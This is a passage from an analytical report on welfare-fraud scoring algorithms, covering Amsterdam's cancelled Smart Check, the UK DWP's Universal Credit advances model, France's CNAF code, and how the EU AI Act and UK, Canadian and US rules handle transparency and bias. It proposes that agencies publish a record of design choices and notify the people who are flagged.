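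Lighthouse Reports obtained and published the underlying counts, so its version deserves more weight than Goelzer's short summary of the evaluation, which omits the numbers. The two accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. The measured gaps had reversed, and the city may also have been unable to tell whether a pilot of this size showed real discrimination.

### The council's advice to stop

The Participation Council, which advised the city on work and welfare, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the council, explained its purpose, data, variables and bias analysis, and answered questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

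The council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city's use of algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

The city reduced the number of variables, removing age and others that might discriminate, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It then continued the project, and the council stopped taking part. "Everyone was against it," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told Guo and colleagues. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. The city had meanwhile won approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal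 Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, felt that officials were informing councillors rather than asking them to vote.

Goelzer concludes that citizen participation played a "crucial role". The Participation Council identified variables that could discriminate, the builders removed them, and the politicians who later ended the project shared many of the council's concerns. This conclusion has some merit, since age might well have stayed in the model without the council's objection, and few consultations on scoring tools have led to the removal of a feature at participants' urging.

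But the council had asked the city to stop, and the city instead revised the design in response to individual objections. Removing age addressed part of the complaint about discrimination, to the extent that other features didn't act as proxies for it. It didn't address proportionality, because the city still intended to score every applicant to find a small number of problems. It also didn't give elected politicians control over the decision. The council was an advisory body, so the city was entitled to overrule it. Officials could have done so openly by weighing their own projections, such as the 125 people spared from debt collection, against the council's argument and stating what pilot result would make them abandon the project.

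The timing is also a reason to doubt the word "crucial". The city cancelled Smart Check 20 months after the council's advice, and only after a pilot with worrying results. Participants could change the features but not stop the tool, and the city would presumably have continued over the council's objection if the pilot had found equal error rates.

### Cancellation and the return to caseworkers

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the tool carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The evaluation went to a council committee in February 2024, and the parties GroenLinks and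 D66 asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April, the city council agreed with the alderman's decision.

By then the Participation Council no longer existed. On 12 December 2023, the city's executive had proposed repealing the ordinance that established it, according to the city government's repeal decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The two decisions may be unrelated, but the people who had first advised stopping had lost their formal place in the discussion before the final vote.

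De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications, perhaps enough to show whether the gap between women and men was real. Any errors during those months would have harmed applicants.

No test can prove that a tool is free of bias, so the alderman's standard, taken literally, would rule out every model and every caseworker. The city's audit office had just raised this issue. In its reply to the office on 10 October 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023), the executive accepted that it should decide for itself whether algorithms were fair and discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to aim for. It planned that discussion for the first half of 2024, so the alderman had to decide on Smart Check first.

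The city put the cost of the project at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to selection by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this decision also had biased results. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the Participation Council had always said so. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the rising cost of living, the paperwork that recipients face and the distrust they feel from officials. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

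Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes a new pilot in the city's enforcement work. Staff would continue to check people based on specific signals but would also check people chosen at random, to find out whether bias affects whom they select. If the random checks covered enough new applications, the city would also learn what share of all applications contain a problem, a figure Smart Check's builders had lacked.

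## Publishing the choices so that affected people can see and contest them

An Amsterdam applicant who wanted to know how Smart Check worked would probably have started with its page in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. That page omits most of the choices people had argued about, even though the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after cancelling the tool.

| What a reader might look for | What the page contains |
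|---|---|
| Features | Their number (15) and broad types, such as "information about assets" |
| Cut-off of 0.56 | Nothing |
| Reweighting by nationality | Nothing |
| Fairness measure | No named measure, only a claim that the model treats groups "more equally" |
| The Participation Council's advice to stop | Nothing |
| Results of the 2023 pilot | A promise to judge the new method once the pilot is over |

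The page marks the tool as out of use but still presents it as fairer than staff and better at choosing applications, which the pilot had put in doubt. It explains which officials review a flag and links to a data protection assessment. Amsterdam gave journalists far more information when they asked, but applicants should be able to find out where the cut-off was without relying on journalists.

### A record of choices

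A register page describes a tool as a whole, but to contest a setting, people need an entry for that setting. Six fields are enough for each entry. The example is the invented benefits office's entry on blank employment histories.

| Field | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | What the tool does, precisely enough to find it in the code | Estimates a blank employment history from similar applicants |
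| Alternatives considered | Every option that someone tried or rejected | Delete the record; fill in "never worked"; fill in the most common history; treat "blank" as a category |
| Who decided | A post, a date, and the people consulted | Head of benefits, 2 March 2026, after a survey of 200 applicants |
| Reason | The judgement, in words an applicant could dispute | "Never worked" states something we don't know, and 28 of the 40 migrants surveyed rejected it |
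| Measured effect on groups | Counts for the chosen option and its main rival | Needless checks with estimation: 21 of 160 migrants (13%), 69 of 740 others (9%). With "never worked": 26 (16%) and 64 (9%). Both find 60 mistakes |
| Review | A date, and a result that would bring it forward | 1 March 2027, or earlier if over 15% of applications have a blank |

An applicants' group reading this entry might notice that nobody considered telephoning the 100 people with blanks to ask for the missing information, and it could raise this as a specific objection that the office can answer.

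Builders will be tempted to invent reasons for their choices afterwards. An entry that reads "Software default, no alternatives considered" is embarrassing but useful, because it shows readers where to look first. Only the few settings that change the results most need a full entry, and one line is enough for the rest. The office should also keep old versions, because someone flagged in May needs to see the settings that applied then.

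### What the law requires, and who gets to read it

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring this record than British, Canadian or American rules do. Tools that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits count as "high-risk" under the Act. It's arguable whether this includes a tool that only picks claims for checking, although the Act's exemption for minor preparatory tasks doesn't cover tools that profile people.

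For high-risk tools, Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers design choices, data preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data measure. It also requires builders to look for bias. Under Annex IV, builders must document the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, the relevance of its parameters, and any trade-offs. Public bodies must assess whom the tool could harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain (Article 27), and must register their use of it in an EU database (Article 49).

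Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties on data, documentation and impact assessment apply to benefit tools from 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

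Lawmakers didn't postpone the part of the AI Act that covers registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists the requirement as "formally" applicable since 2 August 2026. But lawmakers did postpone the rules for deciding which tools are high-risk, so it is hard to see what an agency would have to register before those rules apply.

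One amendment should help builders sooner. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Lawmakers have extended that permission to cover organisations that use these systems, as well as other AI tools. An agency that keeps a sensitive attribute only for testing now has a stronger legal basis for doing so.

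Since 2024, British government policy has required central departments to complete a form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. No statute requires this, and departments may leave out anything they could withhold under freedom of information law.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to answer a long questionnaire before launch and publish the result. The answers produce an impact score, and a higher score brings stricter duties, such as outside review. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets 15% off its score, so a tool with a raw score of 54% would drop to 46%, moving from the third of four levels to the second. Readers can learn from the published answers whether a department tested for bias, but not which cut-off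 it chose.

In the United States, a White House budget office memo of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI, including testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. The 2024 memo it replaced also directed agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, but the 2025 list of minimum practices omits this. Neither memo applies to counties, so Allegheny's tool isn't covered.

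| Rules | What the public sees | What mainly authorities or the agency see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A short description of the tool and a summary of the impact assessment | Design choices and reasons, data cleaning, test results |
| UK standard | The completed form | Whatever the department withholds |
| Canadian directive | Answers to the questionnaire | Most of the underlying tests and settings |
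| US federal memo | An entry in a list of AI uses | The impact assessment and test results |

Under the EU rules, nearly everything in the record of choices will be written down, but affected people will get only a summary. An agency can publish more than the law requires.

Registers also omit many tools. In the year the British form became compulsory, Tech Monitor reported that public bodies used at least 55 automated tools, while the official register listed nine. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, many of them experiments, and found only 5% in the Dutch register, which was still voluntary. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in the lists of 15 of 20 federal agencies. These studies checked whether agencies had listed and described their tools, so an entry could pass all of them and still include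 as little about settings as Amsterdam's does.

### France's code and Britain's error rates

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores households on their risk of having been overpaid and uses the scores to choose whom to check. In November 2023, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two versions of the scoring algorithm, used between 2010 and 2018. CNAF had refused to release the version then in use.

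With the code, anyone could invent a household, change one fact and see how the score changed. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood raised it, as did working while receiving a disability benefit. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. The code shows what raises a score, but working out how often the score is wrong, and for whom, also requires claimants' records.

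Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has disclosed roughly the reverse. Its model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. An advance is a loan to cover the weeks before the first payment. Staff review the requests the model rates as high-risk and decide whether to pay.

A minister told MPs that bias checks had found no areas of concern and that the outcomes would be published in summer 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The department's annual report mentioned a fairness analysis but gave no results, as the legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then got the analysis through a freedom of information request. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability,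 marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP published a newer assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in July 2025. It uses ratios to compare each group with a larger reference group on how often the model refers a request to staff and how often staff refuse a referred request, but it doesn't give the actual rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from each reference group and that staff refuse 40 of those.

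| Group and its reference group | Referral ratio | Refusal ratio | Referred | Refused | Needlessly referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reference group | 1 | 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 227 | 88 | 139 |
| Aged 55–65 (aged 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 280 | 65 | 215 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 83 | 8 | 75 |

DWP counts an outcome as "good" when both ratios are on the same side of 1, so couples passed. Yet in this example couples face more needless referrals than single people, because so few of their referrals are correct. That would be true whenever staff refuse more than about 21% of the single claimants referred to them. Non-UK nationals are at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to face a needless referral, which follows from the published ratios without any assumption about the refusal rate.

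DWP saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" but said it would retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. In its defence, a needless referral typically delays the money by one day, a much smaller harm than being investigated in Amsterdam or Rotterdam. But a refusal is an official's judgement, not proof of fraud, so if staff are readier to refuse foreigners, the model will look more accurate for foreigners than it is.

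One claim in the assessment can't be right as worded. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. It says it made the sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the model's referrals, so the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP presumably means that it drew the same fraction of each kind. Readers could check this if DWP published the counts.

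The Public Accounts Committee questioned DWP's officials in December 2025 (*Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). Peter Schofield, who runs the department, said the model was a small part of its fraud controls. He said DWP had not published the previous assessment "because we might give too much away" and had briefed MPs privately. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025) later put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

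His colleague Neil Couling had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment. Couling argued that fraudsters pretend to be disabled, for example, because it pays more, so a model that finds them will appear to target disabled people. This does make the figures hard to interpret. But needless referrals affect honest people, most of whom presumably do belong to the group they report, and the new name makes the effect on them easier to overlook.

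When asked about older claimants, Couling said that the model flags pensioners, who can normally claim only through a younger partner. An MP pointed out that the problem began at age 45. Couling answered that some couples have large age gaps. This explanation fits poorly with the finding that the model refers couples less often than single people, although older couples may be an exception.

Twelve days after the hearing, DWP published the model's transparency form, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It withheld 17 fields under the law enforcement exemption, including those on how it cleaned the data, how complete and representative the data were, and how often it uses the model. In the field for alternatives, DWP wrote only that its other fraud controls complement the model.

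Some watchdogs have seen more. The IMA, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and met DWP to discuss classified information. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor, and that it closed the case. This assurance is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, because a model can pick up nationality through other features. The public has to take the IMA's word that it looked into this.

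In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures. The advances model does refer requests to staff for a fraud check, so the answer depends on distinguishing a check from an investigation, which few claimants would do.

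A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a live test of a model that picks existing claims for a Targeted Case Review, with staff still making the decisions. Couling had told the committee to expect such models, including ones for undeclared partners and self-employed earnings. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP's own analyses of several pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness.

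The stakes are higher than with advances. DWP reviewed 900,000 cases in a year, and Couling said about 28% had something wrong. At that rate, about 650,000 people a year go through a review that finds nothing. A good model could spare many of them, but a bad one could concentrate the needless reviews on a few groups. DWP should therefore publish counts for each group before it expands the test.

### Whether openness helps people cheat

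Schofield has also warned that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. CNAF used a similar argument to keep its current code secret.

The argument that publication enables gaming is weak for features that people can't change or are unlikely to change. A 58-year-old woman can't change her age, and nobody in Allegheny can undo a night in jail. Few French families would move out of a poor neighbourhood to improve a score. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that harmful gaming is possible only under fairly narrow conditions, and that agencies and companies overstate the threat. Some changes in behaviour are also welcome. If applicants learn that a missing payslip leads to a check, more of them will attach one.

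Identity theft gives DWP a good reason to withhold its model's exact weights, even the weight for age. Couling told the committee that fraud involving advances often uses hijacked identities. A thief with fifty stolen identities can't change anyone's date of birth, but if he knew the weights, he could choose the identities that the model scores as low risk.

That reason doesn't apply to most of the 17 fields. A thief who knew how many training records were incomplete, or the error rates for each group, still wouldn't know which identity to use. The way a tool fills gaps is a borderline case. If a blank employment history scores better than an irregular one, people with irregular work have a reason to leave it blank, but the office can prevent this by making the field compulsory.

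An agency could publish the features, the fairness measure, the results for each group and the full code of retired versions, and share the current weights only with auditors. It can also measure whether people are gaming the tool. The benefits office misses 40 mistakes among the 850 applications it doesn't flag, or 4.7%. If it checked 15 of these unflagged applications at random each month, it would find eight or nine mistakes a year. A rise to twenty after publication would be a warning that people may be gaming the tool. Until the office sees such a rise, it can only guess that publication is a risk.

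### Whether notice leads to successful challenges

People can contest a flag only if they know about it. DWP doesn't tell its staff which referrals came from the model, and it mixes in random cases. This is a sensible way to stop staff from simply trusting the score, but it also prevents them from telling a claimant why a request was held up. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, with "no distinct process for the model", but someone whose advance is only late has no refusal to appeal against.

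Organisations have had to piece together how DWP uses automation. The Work Rights Centre, a charity, had clients whose Universal Credit payments stopped unexpectedly, and it used freedom of information requests to investigate why. Public Law Project (2024) sent a letter on the charity's behalf, which argued that DWP's use of automation was unlawful. *Good decision making*, an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a challenge to the profiling of claimants as a whole only as something that could happen "in principle".

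The AI Act will require agencies to tell people when a high-risk tool helps make a decision about them, and gives them a right to an explanation of the tool's role. There is little systematic evidence on how often such notices lead to a successful challenge, but a few well-documented cases suggest that notice alone achieves little.

In Michigan, a computer system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state posted many of the notices to online accounts that people had stopped using, so they missed the deadline to appeal and learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds. Officials later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and found that 93% were wrong.

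Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government chose to prepare income data by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year, and it sent people notices demanding money back on that basis. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. Those rulings were not public, and the government didn't appeal against them. It kept averaging until a test case in 2019.

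A group of disabled adults in Idaho had more success when they sued the state, with help from the ACLU, for cutting their care budgets using a formula it called a trade secret. The lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula. According to the ACLU, the builders had discarded about two thirds of their records because of errors. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the method violated the claimants' right to due process. In South Africa, too, almost all internal appeals over the relief grant reportedly failed, but two organisations persuaded a court to strike down the grant's definition of income.

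An individual appeal can correct one person's result. Changing a setting seems to take someone who can see many cases at once, usually with a lawyer and access to the agency's documents. The benefits office could make this easier with a notice that points to the setting:

> A computer model selected your application for a check. About 6 in 10 applications it selects turn out to be correct. You left your employment history blank, so the model estimated it. You can send us your actual history, and you can read here why we estimate missing histories and what other options we considered.

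The office should send copies of these notices, with names removed, to advice centres. It should also publish how many people corrected an estimate and how often the correction removed the flag. If 30 people correct an estimate in a month and 20 of them lose the flag, the office has good reason to reconsider the setting before its review date.
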